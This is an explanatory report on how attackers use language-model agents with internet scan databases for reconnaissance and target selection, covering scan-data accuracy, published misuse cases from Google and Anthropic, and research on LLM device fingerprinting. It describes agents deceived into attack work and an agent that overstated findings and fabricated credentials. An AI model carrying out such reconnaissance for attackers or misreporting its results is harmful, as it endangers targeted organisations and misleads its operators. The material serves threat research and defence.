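# AI-assisted reconnaissance and target selection using internet scan data

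## What internet scan data records and what it leaves out

Internet scan data records which machines respond when contacted over the public internet. Several companies collect it continuously and sell access to scan databases, which are searchable records of internet addresses and the services that answered there. Network owners search these databases for equipment they have forgotten about, and researchers use them to count products. Attackers use them for reconnaissance (learning what a possible victim runs before trying to break in) and target selection. Some attackers have begun to give part of that work to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

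A human attacker can follow up only a few of the machines on a long list, and many of the others may be safe only for that reason. Software that reads records quickly and cheaply could let attackers follow up more of them, though it would start from the same incomplete data.

### From address to record

Machines on the internet reach each other by numerical address. The older address system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion (2³²) addresses, few enough to try one by one. At each address a machine can offer services on up to 65,536 numbered ports, which work like extensions behind one telephone number. By convention, websites use ports 80 and 443. A service usually responds to a connection with text or data called a banner, which often includes the product's name and version. An encrypted service also presents a certificate, a signed file that lists the service's domain names and sometimes the organisation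 behind them.

ZMap, an open-source scanner released in 2013, made it easy to try every address. It sends each one a short request to open a connection on a given port and records which addresses accept. According to ZMap's *About the Project*, scanning one port across the whole public IPv4 space takes 4.5 minutes with enough bandwidth. Trying addresses in numerical order would flood one network after another, so ZMap scrambles the order. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) explains the original method, which uses the prime number p = 2³² + 15. From a starting number x, the program computes the next as g·x mod p, with a multiplier g for which the sequence passes through every number from 1 to p − 1 before it repeats. The program probes each valid address as its number comes up, and doesn't need a list of the addresses it has already tried.

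Scanning all 65,536 ports at 4.5 minutes each would take about 205 days. The unusual ports matter because only 3% of web services run on port 80. According to *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of the scanning company of that name, the company scans roughly 200 ports of interest every day, runs a background scan of all ports that takes nine months, and uses statistical models to guess where else services are likely to be.

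An open port is still weak evidence of a service, because some firewalls accept connections on behalf of machines that offer nothing. Censys therefore contacts each promising address a second time. Its scanner waits to see whether the host sends anything first, then tries the protocol that normally belongs to the port, then other common ones. A mail server that receives a web request, for example, returns a mail error, which reveals that it is a mail server. Censys builds the record only after this exchange. It adds the approximate location and the registered holder of the address, and applies just over 10,000 fixed rules that match responses to products. Fingerprinting means working out the product and version from what a host returns. The record therefore mixes what the host sent with what Censys inferred, and a user may not notice which is which.

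### Shodan, Censys and FOFA

Shodan, an American service, started in 2009 and drew attention to the cameras and industrial equipment that people had left open to the internet. Censys began in 2015 as an American research project and became a company in 2018. The Chinese service FOFA also dates from 2015. ZoomEye (China, 2013) and Netlas (Armenia, 2021) offer similar services. In *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2024) studied Shodan, Censys, FOFA and ZoomEye using 28 honeypots, which are decoy systems that record whoever contacts them. Over a year, they logged 7.4 million requests from the four companies' scanners.

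The companies differ in how openly they scan. FOFA typically changed its scanning addresses every three months, and a network owner could not tell from public registration data that a scan came from FOFA or ZoomEye. Wu and colleagues found that only Censys, of the four companies, let owners opt out. They also found records that went well beyond banners. Shodan sold access to 904,303 images from cameras and remote desktops, and listed entries from inside 68,543 open databases of one type. Wu and colleagues regard much of this collection as unethical. Censys staff reply that recording only that a service is present would not show who owns a dangerous system or how exposed it is, and that Censys never bypasses authentication. Censys also withholds some data on industrial equipment and vulnerabilities from ordinary users, because attackers have used scan databases to find victims.

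Searching a scan database leaves no trace on the machines listed in it. The query goes to the company that runs the database, which returns what its scanners collected earlier, and nothing reaches the host. The host's logs may contain a record of the company's earlier scan, but not of the people who later read the result. Contacting the host directly leaves at least a source address and a time in any log the owner keeps, and often the request itself. An attacker can therefore study a machine unobserved through stored data, and risks being noticed only when they contact it for information the database doesn't have.

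Language models enter this process as agents, which work in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next step until they judge the task finished or something stops them. To search a scan database, an agent needs a tool server, which is software that lets it call an outside service. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such connections. The tool server passes the agent's query to the database and returns the matching records as text. For the host, this is no different from a person typing the query. An agent with no other tools cannot check whether a record is still accurate.

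### One host, three findings

Suppose a small veterinary clinic runs a file-sharing server so its staff can open X-rays from home. A scan database lists the server's address and port, a banner with the version number 4.2, and a certificate with the clinic's domain name. The server is exposed, meaning anyone on the internet can reach it, whether or not it has a weakness.

Now the manufacturer announces a flaw in every version before 4.3. The record suggests that the server is vulnerable, meaning that it runs a version or setting with a known weakness. But the clinic's software supplier may have fixed the flaw in version 4.2 without changing the version number, a common practice known as backporting. The banner would look the same, but the weakness would be gone. Or the flaw may be present, but in a guest-upload feature that the clinic switched off years ago. The server is then vulnerable but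 not exploitable, because nobody can use the weakness with the server configured this way.

Scan databases often attach vulnerability labels to their records, mostly based on the version number. Shodan marks such labels "unverified" and warns that they can include significant numbers of false positives. In *Trust but Verify*, Huang, Griffioen and colleagues (2025) tested 104,930 combinations of address and port that Shodan had labelled with at least one of 37 known flaws. They sent each a harmless request designed to draw a telltale response from a system with the flaw. The test contradicted more than 95% of the labels based on banners. Shodan itself ran both a banner check and a direct test for two flaws, and no host appeared in both sets of results.

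In a controlled trial on systems in a known state, the test raised no false alarms but found only 79% of the vulnerable ones. The banner-based sample covered about 20 of the 8,199 flaws that Shodan labels from banners. Neither limit comes close to explaining a 95% gap. Labels that Shodan had confirmed with a direct test were correct far more often, though for many flaws Huang and colleagues found several times as many affected hosts as Shodan did. An attacker or AI agent that trusted the banner-based labels would spend most of its effort on machines without the flaw and miss many that had it.

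### Errors in the records

The most common problem with scan data is that it is out of date. In August 2024, Censys staff looked up 10,000 random addresses in five databases and then contacted every service listed to check whether it still existed.

| Database | Services reported | Share still accurate | Estimated live services, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 92% | 730 million |
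| Shodan | 810 million | 68% | 550 million |
| FOFA | 3.1 billion | 20% | 403 million |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 10% | 346 million |
| Netlas | 877 million | 49% | 270 million |

Censys had an interest in this comparison, but the ranking follows from the age of the records, and anyone can check their dates. Everything in Censys was less than 48 hours old, while some ZoomEye entries went back more than three years. Censys marks a service for removal when it stops responding and deletes it after 72 hours. Huang and colleagues, who have no stake in the comparison, found a similar problem in Shodan, where on average more than a quarter of the combinations they had drawn from its July 2024 results did not respond when they tested them over the following weeks.

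Even an up-to-date scan database misses some services. Censys staff compared their records with a separate random scan and estimated that the records held 98% of services on the ten busiest ports, but 62% of services across all ports. Scanners also differ in how quickly they find new services. When the staff switched on 100 honeypots in September 2024, Censys took 12.3 hours on average to find them and Shodan took 76.5 hours.

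Mobile carriers, home internet providers and cloud companies also reassign addresses from one customer to another. A machine recorded at one address on Monday may have moved to another by Thursday, and its old address may belong to someone unconnected with it. The Censys staff write that they have no validated way to follow a device from one address to the next. Relying on an old record could therefore lead a defender to warn the wrong organisation or an attacker to target the wrong one.

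Some of the machines in scan data are honeypots, decoys that imitate real systems to attract attackers. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) examined about 150,000 addresses in Censys data that appeared to run industrial control systems, the equipment that operates pumps, power grids and production lines. It looked for signs such as known honeypot signatures or an implausible number of open ports, and estimated that 15% of the addresses were honeypots in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. About a third of those identifications were of low confidence, so the true share could be lower. For some protocols, the estimated share reached 92%.

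Careless labelling also produces false positives. In 2024 Shodan reported 216,000 hosts running CODESYS, a type of industrial control software, but Censys staff could confirm only 2,600. Shodan had been counting anything on a certain port whose response contained the words "operating" and "system", which matches many ordinary web servers.

Scanning by address also misses many websites, because one address can serve thousands of them. The server chooses which site to show based on the name the visitor requests, so a scanner that knows only the address gets a default page or an error. Most web services are reachable only by name. Censys collects names from public certificate logs and other sources and visits those sites separately, but it refreshes them monthly, while it refreshes ordinary hosts daily. Services such as Cloudflare, which receive a site's traffic and pass it on, further hide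 the machine behind them. In *OpenClaw in the Wild*, its study of one popular AI assistant, Censys noted that there are no authoritative public figures on how many installations sit behind Cloudflare.

Finally, some networks block scanners. *On the Origin of Scanning* (Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues, 2020) compared identical scans run from several networks at once in late 2019. Six academic scanners each reached an average of 97.2% of web hosts, while Censys reached only 92.5%, largely because a few big providers blocked it. Censys could not reach 27% of hosts in South Africa or 43% in Bangladesh. It now scans from three continents, which should recover hosts that one route misses. Blocking Censys keeps a network out of Censys's records, but everyone else can still reach that network.

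### The exposed internet in 2026 and its long tail

The newest counts, from Censys's annual report, show parts of the internet changing at very different speeds, with AI software changing fastest. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 164,088 addresses exposed at least one of 44 AI-related products in October 2025 and 267,915 did in July 2026, a rise of 63%. The most common product was n8n, a tool for automating office and software tasks, with 113,926 hosts. Of the n8n servers that disclosed their version, 76.1% ran one with a known flaw of the highest severity class, but version data alone does not show how many of the servers are exploitable. The number of exposed control panels for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, rose from two on 11 January 2026 to 85,478 on 7 April.

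Censys tracked four business products, including Microsoft SharePoint Server and the file-transfer software Cleo MFT, from January 2024 to May 2026. For each product, the share held by the oldest group of versions changed by about one percentage point or less. Pogorelec attributes this to installations that are probably abandoned. Owners who still maintain their software can upgrade quickly under pressure. The median monthly upgrade rate for Cleo hosts was 1.9% until a criminal gang began claiming attacks on the product, and by January 2025, 63% of the Cleo hosts still online had moved to a newer version. Shadowserver (2026), a non-profit that runs its own daily scans, counted more than 511,000 copies of Microsoft's web server that were past their end of life in March 2026. More than 227,000 of them were too old for Microsoft's extended security updates.

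The number of exposed industrial control systems grew slowly, from about 129,000 hosts in 2024 to about 134,000 in early 2026, and even this increase is uncertain. In July 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reported Censys's preliminary count as 138,000. Censys (2026) then inspected the hosts again and removed about 4,000 that it decided were probably not real control systems. That correction was nearly as large as the reported increase.

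Many of the systems in these counts belong to the long tail, the large number of exposed systems that each offer an attacker little. Some are rare products. When Censys staff searched for industrial protocols in 2024, they confirmed 42,000 hosts for the most common one, 49 for a General Electric protocol and 12 for HART. An attacker who learned to break into one of those 12 HART hosts could use the same method on only 11 others. The rest of the long tail is common products run by small organisations, like the clinic's file server, where a method of attack may work on thousands of machines but each victim has little worth stealing.

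Scan data records what a machine runs, so it can measure the rare products reasonably well. It is much worse at identifying small organisations, because the registered holder of an address is often the internet provider. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports that about 70% of exposed industrial hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration usually names the provider. Verizon's cellular network accounts for 27.5% of the exposed screens that operators use to run industrial equipment. In the address records, a town's water pump and a factory's production line on that network both appear to belong to Verizon.

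## What AI companies have found in the misuse of their models

An attacker who looks up a machine in a scan database leaves no trace on that machine. But if the attacker uses a commercial AI model for the lookup, the company that runs the model may have a record of the request, the tools the model called and the account that made the request. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published findings from such records since 2024. Google also draws on break-ins that Mandiant, its incident-response unit, has investigated. Each company sees mainly its own users and decides which cases to publish, so the reports are better evidence that a kind of misuse has happened than of how common it is.

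### Research on people and research on machines

Much of the reconnaissance in these reports concerns people. Attackers use a model to find out who works in a finance department, who manages them and which email addresses an organisation uses. They then write phishing messages, which trick the recipient into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. The February 2026 edition of the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described at least four groups that used Google's Gemini model for this kind of research. One, which Google calls UNC6418, looked for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

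The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers frequently used models for work that would once have taken a lot of manual effort, such as charting the hierarchy of a large company's finance, security or personnel department. One attacker tried to identify the exact make and model of a computer that a high-value target used, and asked an AI model to find photographs of the person using it.

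Scan databases are most useful for finding exposed machines that an attacker can break into directly, without having to trick someone as in phishing. The reports contain fewer cases of this than of phishing, but the models' role in them grew quickly between 2024 and 2026.

### Questions about industrial controllers

In the earliest cases, people asked a chatbot questions. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed the accounts of five state-linked groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models mostly for translation, coding help and background research. OpenAI judged that the models added little to what ordinary tools offered.

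OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations: an update* (October 2024) describes a case that came closer to target selection. It involved CyberAv3ngers, a group that the United States government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In late 2023, the group broke into programmable logic controllers, the small computers that operate pumps and valves, at American water utilities. Many of those controllers were open to the internet and had a default password or none. Members of the group later asked ChatGPT which industrial routers and controllers were common in Jordan, and what the default passwords were for certain industrial devices.

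The group had apparently chosen a type of equipment and a region before it asked ChatGPT anything. ChatGPT supplied product information of the kind found in a manual, and OpenAI concluded that this gave the group no new capability. The group would still have needed a scan database or a scan of its own to find the addresses where such controllers responded.

### Google's cases

Fortune (2025) reported in January that hacking groups from China, North Korea, Iran, Russia and more than a dozen other countries had used Google's Gemini to assist their operations. That November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described a suspected China-linked actor that used Gemini for initial reconnaissance on targets it was already interested in. The actor then sought help with unfamiliar systems, including cloud infrastructure and Kubernetes, software that manages large numbers of applications. Google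 judged that the actor had become more productive without gaining new capabilities. It saw a bigger change in malware, where it had found the first programs that query a language model while they run.

In February 2026 Google wrote that it had not yet seen any state-linked group achieve "breakthrough capabilities" that fundamentally changed the threat. The same report described APT31, a Chinese group, using Gemini for more than factual questions. The group approached Gemini under a false pretext and mentioned that it was trying out Hexstrike, a tool server that lets a model operate security-testing programs. It had Gemini analyse weaknesses and test results for specific targets it had chosen in the United States, and write plans for further testing. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved, and did not report a break-in.

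Three months later Google described agents that ran the tools themselves. A suspected China-linked actor had used these agents against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent used Hexstrike and recorded the targets' exposed systems in a temporal knowledge graph, a database that stores facts, the links between them and when they were true. It switched between reconnaissance tools based on its own reasoning. The actor also used Strix, a system of cooperating agents, to find weaknesses and test whether they were real.

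A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that starts a new session without notes has to discover everything again. The lasting record of the target lets it continue from earlier work and notice what has changed. The dates in the record are especially useful because scan data soon goes out of date. But if the agent records a wrong fingerprint, the error can mislead every later session.

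Google did not report who chose the two organisations or whether the actor got into either of them. Both are specific, prominent companies, which suggests that a person chose them.

The next update, in September 2026, included a much broader attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and assembled a group of agents there from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents scanned for weaknesses and collected credentials such as passwords and access keys, fixing errors and changing their internet addresses without human help. The attacker obtained thousands of credentials belonging to other parties in less than six hours. The traffic looked legitimate to recipients because it came from the victim's addresses.

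The news site CyberInsider added that Google considered the agents' speed and independence new, but not the hacking techniques. Neither article explains how the attacker drew up the list of systems to scan. The number of credentials suggests a wide sweep in which nobody considered the victims one by one.

Google found an attacker's server exposed to the internet. The server ran a reconnaissance platform called Recon, which included written instructions and memory files for agents and could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets. CyberInsider does not explain how the platform's operators chose where to look.

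A China-linked espionage group used Gemini to design an agent that would observe a target, reason about what to do, scan the target's ports and analyse the services it found. The group tried to build the agent but did not succeed, and Google disabled the assets the group was using. SiliconANGLE also reported that another suspected China-linked group had apparently run open-weight models, which anyone can download, inside cloud systems it had broken into. This kept AI companies from seeing its prompts.

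### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which Claude carried out most of the operation for a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and calls it GTG-1002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for people who abuse AI. The group built an attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used MCP tool servers to connect it to ordinary security-testing programs. It deceived Claude about the purpose of the work.

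People entered the organisations to attack, which included technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude decided where to look within them. The system ran Claude against several targets at once. Claude catalogued their systems, examined how users logged in and looked for weaknesses. In one of the few successful break-ins, Claude mapped the internal network and picked out the most valuable systems, such as databases.

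The operators gave approval at set points, including before Claude attacked a weakness, before it used stolen credentials to move further into a network, and before it took data out. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an attack and using it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval, or about 1% to 14% of the total time. Across the whole campaign, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

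The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. One obstacle was that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything it reported.

In scan data, vulnerability labels based on banners are often wrong. An agent that reported them as confirmed flaws would pass the errors on to its operators.

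### A reconnaissance loop built on a scan database

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, a group it calls GTG-10007 used a scan database. Anthropic did not describe GTG-1002 as using one. It regards GTG-10007's work as espionage. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates at a university there, and one of the group was interviewing for a job in offensive security.

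GTG-10007 ran several automated workflows in parallel, one of which did reconnaissance continuously. The operators started it with sectors of interest, which it used to set the scope of its scans. It queried an asset search engine, a type of scan database, through a dedicated tool server, and probing tools fingerprinted the results. The workflow then mapped the exposed systems it had identified and checked possible ways in against known vulnerabilities. It saved each round's findings in a persistent project memory and used them to widen the set of targets for the next round.

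A scan database can cover a whole sector quickly, and fresh probing can correct its older records. Comparing the results with known flaws then narrows the list to hosts that appear vulnerable, though not all of them will be exploitable.

The loop also divides the choice of targets between people and software. In the 2025 campaign, a person had to specify each target organisation. Here the operators chose sectors, and the workflow could find organisations they had not thought of. Anthropic's description does not specify whether an operator approved each addition to the target set.

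Across all its activities, GTG-10007 targeted roughly 50 organisations in education, retail, energy, technology, healthcare, finance, manufacturing and government. The operators broke into an education-technology company and took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data. They got into a retail company's production systems and showed that they could change them. They also took citizens' names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic does not break these results down by workflow, so it is unclear how many of the targets came from the reconnaissance loop, or whether any of the three break-ins did.

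The automated workflows targeted organisations around the world, including foreign government and diplomatic agencies and more than a dozen Chinese companies, but Anthropic found that the human operators limited their hands-on work to victims in China. This finding is hard to reconcile with the records from the Southeast Asian agency, unless an automated workflow retrieved them.

In a separate workflow, agents looked for unknown flaws in network appliances, the devices that connect and protect an organisation's network. They studied the manufacturers' software, wrote attacks on suspected weaknesses and tested them on copies in a laboratory. One such workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The wider effort produced working attacks on several families of appliances, and the group also tried to break into appliances of those types at government organisations in several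 countries.

A new flaw is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know which organisations run the affected product, and a scan database can list them. Anthropic does not describe a direct handover from the flaw-finding agents to the reconnaissance loop, though the group's workstreams shared tools, infrastructure and campaign records.

### Machine research in the service of phishing

GTG-20006, an actor in the same report, used reconnaissance of machines mainly to prepare attacks on people. Anthropic considers it a Russian espionage operation, and Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. It was particularly interested in military drones.

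The actor scanned email services and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. It used AI to fingerprint such systems and gather public information, then used the results to build lists of people to phish. It gained access mainly through phishing that abused a genuine sign-in process for cloud email. Agents also watched for security products that detected the actor's malicious software, and rebuilt the software until those products no longer detected it.

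A person made each targeting decision, even when the actor began with a large pool of possible victims. The actor broke into at least three companies that provide guest wifi to hotels, then used guest records and data from guests' devices to focus on people connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers.

The actor copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took mail records from at least eight organisations through its attacks on cloud email. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises in its report.

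### How Google's and Anthropic's assessments compare

When Anthropic published the GTG-1002 case in November 2025, it called the campaign a fundamental shift in how advanced attackers use AI. Three months later, Google reported that no state-linked group had achieved a breakthrough. Anthropic was describing how much of a campaign a model had carried out, while Google was judging whether attackers had gained an ability that changed the overall threat. GTG-1002 relied on ordinary tools and got into only a handful of organisations, so it could be a shift by Anthropic's measure without being a breakthrough by Google's.

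Google also wrote in its February edition that it had found a tool advertised as having autonomous agents, but no evidence of such capabilities in real attacks. This is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier account of agents being used in a real campaign, though Google may have meant only what its own investigators had seen.

By September 2026, Google and Anthropic had both found that agents were using familiar techniques faster and with less human labour. They differed somewhat on how far the automation went. Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets. Anthropic reported operations in which agents attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision, but added that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from what the agents found, and reviewing results.

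Three more cases from Anthropic's September report differ in how the attackers arrived at their victims.

| Operation | How it arrived at its targets | What the agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Kept a file that set the scope for each target; attacked about 30 AI companies in four days | Looked for weaknesses, attacked them and retested what they found | Stole an AI vendor's access keys, but never reached the unreleased Claude model it wanted |
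| GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist | Chose European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers | Reconnaissance, code review and checking of findings | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Mostly followed stolen or leaked credentials, some from a search of 1.8 million Android apps | Explored victims' systems and extracted data | In one breach, took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software supplier |

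The ShinyHunters affiliates did not need to pick an organisation in advance, because a working credential often determined the victim. They used conventional software to search Android apps for passwords and keys, so no model chose the victims. Opportunistic crime of this kind led Anthropic to write that obscurity no longer protects anything connected to the internet, but these cases can't support such a broad claim.

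Google changed its position in November, when it released a new threat report with a blog post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), that also promotes the company's AI security products. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe they have found the first attack that AI ran with no person involved at any stage. The evidence came from a server that the attackers used to prepare their operations. The server held a system called exploit_agent, which monitored widely used web software for security updates. It compared the code before and after each update, inferred the flaw, wrote an attack and launched it. Data about victims pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

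This covers the technical work from a new patch to a break-in, which is more than Google had seen in September. It is weaker evidence about how the victims were chosen, because an attack can run without supervision against victims a person selected at the start. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that a comment in one of the system's files described it as a pilot, and that the data suggested the operator was interested in French websites. Neither Otto nor Markovic says how the system found sites running the affected software, or whether the operator had restricted it to France.

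Google also found that current agent frameworks work faster but are easier to detect, because they leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. In February its chief analyst, John Hultquist, had told CyberScoop that some espionage groups might not want agents for that reason, and that smaller criminal groups would probably benefit more. The espionage groups GTG-10007 and GTG-20006 nevertheless both automated reconnaissance, and in November Google reported that suspected China-linked espionage groups were experimenting with agent frameworks. A group that wants to stay hidden can still safely automate its searches of a scan database.

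## How a model turns an aim into a list of identified hosts

An agent that searches a scan database starts from an aim in ordinary language, such as "find the heating controllers in our schools that are open to the internet". It has to turn that aim into a query the database accepts, then identify each host in the results before it can choose among them. Both the query and the identification can be wrong without producing an error message.

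### Writing and revising the search

Each scan database has its own search language. A search specifies values for fields such as the country, the port or the title of a web page. The services use different names for similar fields and different syntax for combining conditions, so a search written for Shodan usually fails on FOFA.

The model first has to separate the criteria the database can filter on from those it cannot. In the example, the database has a field for country and may have one for product, but it has none for whether a building is a school. The model needs a substitute for that field, such as a word in the certificate or the name of the address's registered holder. The quality of the final list depends largely on that substitute.

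General-purpose models make mistakes in these search languages. They often replace a field name with a sensible synonym that the database doesn't recognise. Censys queries are especially error-prone because the fields are nested several levels deep and a shortened name is invalid. Models make fewer of these mistakes when the request comes with the documentation and a few worked examples. ZoomEye's official tool server, for instance, gives the model a guide to the search syntax along with the search tool.

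A valid search may still not match what the user intended. *SecKQL-Agent*, which describes a system that writes searches for security analysts hunting intruders, lists this mismatch among the main problems in its field. To address it, the model checks in a last step whether the search results fit the request. The same check would suit a scan database, where a quick look at twenty results often shows that half are not what the user was looking for.

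Human researchers work this way too. For *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), a team used FOFA to find 15 kinds of software for running language models. They built searches from the identifying features of each one, such as its usual port, page title and icon. Then they inspected the pages and headers of the results and refined the searches to remove false matches. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services. An agent with a tool server can go through the same cycle, but it needs some way to recognise false matches.

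Netlas' *AI-Driven Attack Surface Discovery* describes a small program, built at the scan-database company, that automates part of this work. The program starts with an organisation's domain name and queries the database for possible further searches and a preview of what each would return. A language model uses the previews to choose whether to run each search in full, run it with a filter or skip it. The program then repeats the process for each new group of assets. Skipping matters because unrelated websites often share an address, and an agent that followed all of them would soon list assets that belong to other organisations. In informal trials before the program was written, ChatGPT correctly identified many of the searches that it could safely skip, which is encouraging but anecdotal evidence from a company that sells the data.

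There is little academic work on the same task. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 system by Liu and colleagues in which an agent queries FOFA for current fingerprint data and adjusts its search strategy based on what it finds. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, mentions what appears to be the same system. The surveys show that researchers have built such an agent, but neither account includes a test set, a baseline or an accuracy figure that would show how well it searches.

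Seventeen of the 100 papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed involve reconnaissance, mostly as the opening phase of a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system). Such tests often start from a target that the user supplies. One agent in the review, AutoPentester, takes a single address as its only input, so its success rate does not measure whether it could have found that address among millions.

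### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how good a list of hosts is. Suppose the education authority in the example has an inventory of 1,400 heating controllers that are open to the internet. The agent's search returns 1,000 hosts, 700 of which are in that inventory. Precision is the share of the results that are correct, here 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. Recall is the share of all the correct hosts that the search found, here 700 out of 1,400, or 50%.

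The agent could drop one of its conditions and search again. If it then gets 3,000 hosts, including 1,200 of the controllers, recall rises to 86% but precision falls to 40%. The authority would probably prefer this longer list, since it wants to disconnect every controller and can check the results against its own records. An attacker who needs only one way in can tolerate poor recall, but poor precision is a bigger problem because each wrong host takes up time, and contacting it may alert someone.

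The authority can calculate recall only because it has an inventory. An attacker has no complete list of the world's heating controllers, nor does a researcher who wants to count them, so they can't easily tell whether a list covers half of the controllers or all of them.

Studies often combine precision and recall into one score, F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The agent's first search has an F1 of 58%. Another common measure is accuracy, the share of all hosts that a system labels correctly.

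Accuracy can hide failure on rare products. If 950 of 1,000 devices come from one large manufacturer and five each from ten small ones, a system that recognises only the large manufacturer is right 95% of the time. But its recall, calculated separately for each manufacturer and then averaged, is one in eleven, or about 9%. Researchers call this a macro average, and it is the more useful figure for judging performance on rare products.

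### Identifying a host without a signature

Scan companies identify most products with fixed rules, called signatures. FOFA advertises more than 350,000 of them, far more than Censys uses, although the number of rules doesn't indicate how accurate they are. Signatures run quickly, need little computing power, and always give the same result for the same response. But someone has to write a signature for each product and update it when the product changes.

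*Device type identification of HTTP/HTTPS network asset based on large language models* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) explains why signature writers fall behind. Even one manufacturer's product lines can differ in their pages, headers and certificates. Many modern devices show a login page with hardly any text or load their content with scripts, which leaves little for a keyword rule to match. New models appear faster than analysts can study them, and administrators change ports and rewrite banners.

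A language model can work from the meaning of a response instead. Suppose a scan record contains a Finnish login page with no brand name, only labels for water temperature and a circulation pump. If nobody has written a signature for the product, the database lists the host as an unknown web server. A model could translate the labels and infer that the host is a heating controller. With a web search tool, it could look for the same labels in a Finnish manual and find the manufacturer. A technician could do the same, but would be unlikely to do it for thousands of pages.

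Reading every record this way would be slow and expensive, since a scan database holds hundreds of millions. *BLMProbe* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2025) reduces the cost by using the language model to write signatures. The model both extracts device names from material on the web and verifies those labels. Some devices also offer services in binary protocols, whose responses contain little readable text. If such a device has a readable page on another port, BLMProbe applies that page's label to the binary service.

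The method produced 488 new signatures for previously unknown devices, 59 of them for binary protocols, and updated 306 existing ones. Tian and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.86% in classifying devices. BLMProbe also identified 5,344 unlabeled devices, more than Shodan or ZoomEye did, but without labels to check against, that count is better evidence of coverage than of correctness. Once a signature exists, ordinary software can apply it to any number of records, so the model has to process a rare product only once.

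*ValQID* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the model on individual pages, but sparingly. Its program breaks a page into objects, such as text fields, forms and buttons, and records how they are connected, because a field's name may mean little until one knows which form it belongs to and what the form does. The program can then ask a small language model short multiple-choice questions about these objects, and the model returns a probability for each possible answer.

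Before each round, the program estimates whether more questions are worth asking. It uses this quantity:

net value = (L before − L after) − λ × cost

L is the loss, which is high when the system gives the correct manufacturer and device type a low probability. The cost term is computing time, and λ sets its weight. In training, the correct labels are known, so the program can calculate the net value of each question or pair of questions. In use, it has to predict that value, and it stops when it predicts that no remaining question has a positive value. This cut the number of questions by 45% on one test set and 53% on another, compared with asking them in a fixed order until the budget ran out, with almost no change in the results.

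### Results on common and rare products

Yang and colleagues compared ValQID with other methods on web responses from two public datasets, DevTag (8,490 test responses) and BLMProbe (2,370). The other methods included two that share the datasets' names, and Qwen3.5, a general-purpose language model with no special training for the task. The DevTag method extracts names and relations from text without a language model.

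| Method | DevTag set: manufacturer correct | DevTag set: macro F1 | BLMProbe set: manufacturer correct | BLMProbe set: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevTag | 57.2% | 45.4% | 13.1% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3.5, untrained for the task | 70.3% | 26.4% | 52.0% | 47.3% |
| BLMProbe | 92.7% | 56.0% | 91.6% | 68.3% |
| ValQID | 95.9% | 75.5% | 96.6% | 93.3% |

The row for Qwen3.5 is probably the closest to what an attacker would get by connecting an ordinary model to a scan database. Qwen3.5 named both the manufacturer and the device type correctly for only 32% of responses in the DevTag set and 47% in the BLMProbe set. A stronger model, or one that could look things up, might do better. The high scores come from systems trained on thousands of labelled examples. An off-the-shelf agent has not had that training, but a capable attacker could add it with extra work, because both datasets are public and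 the model inside ValQID is small.

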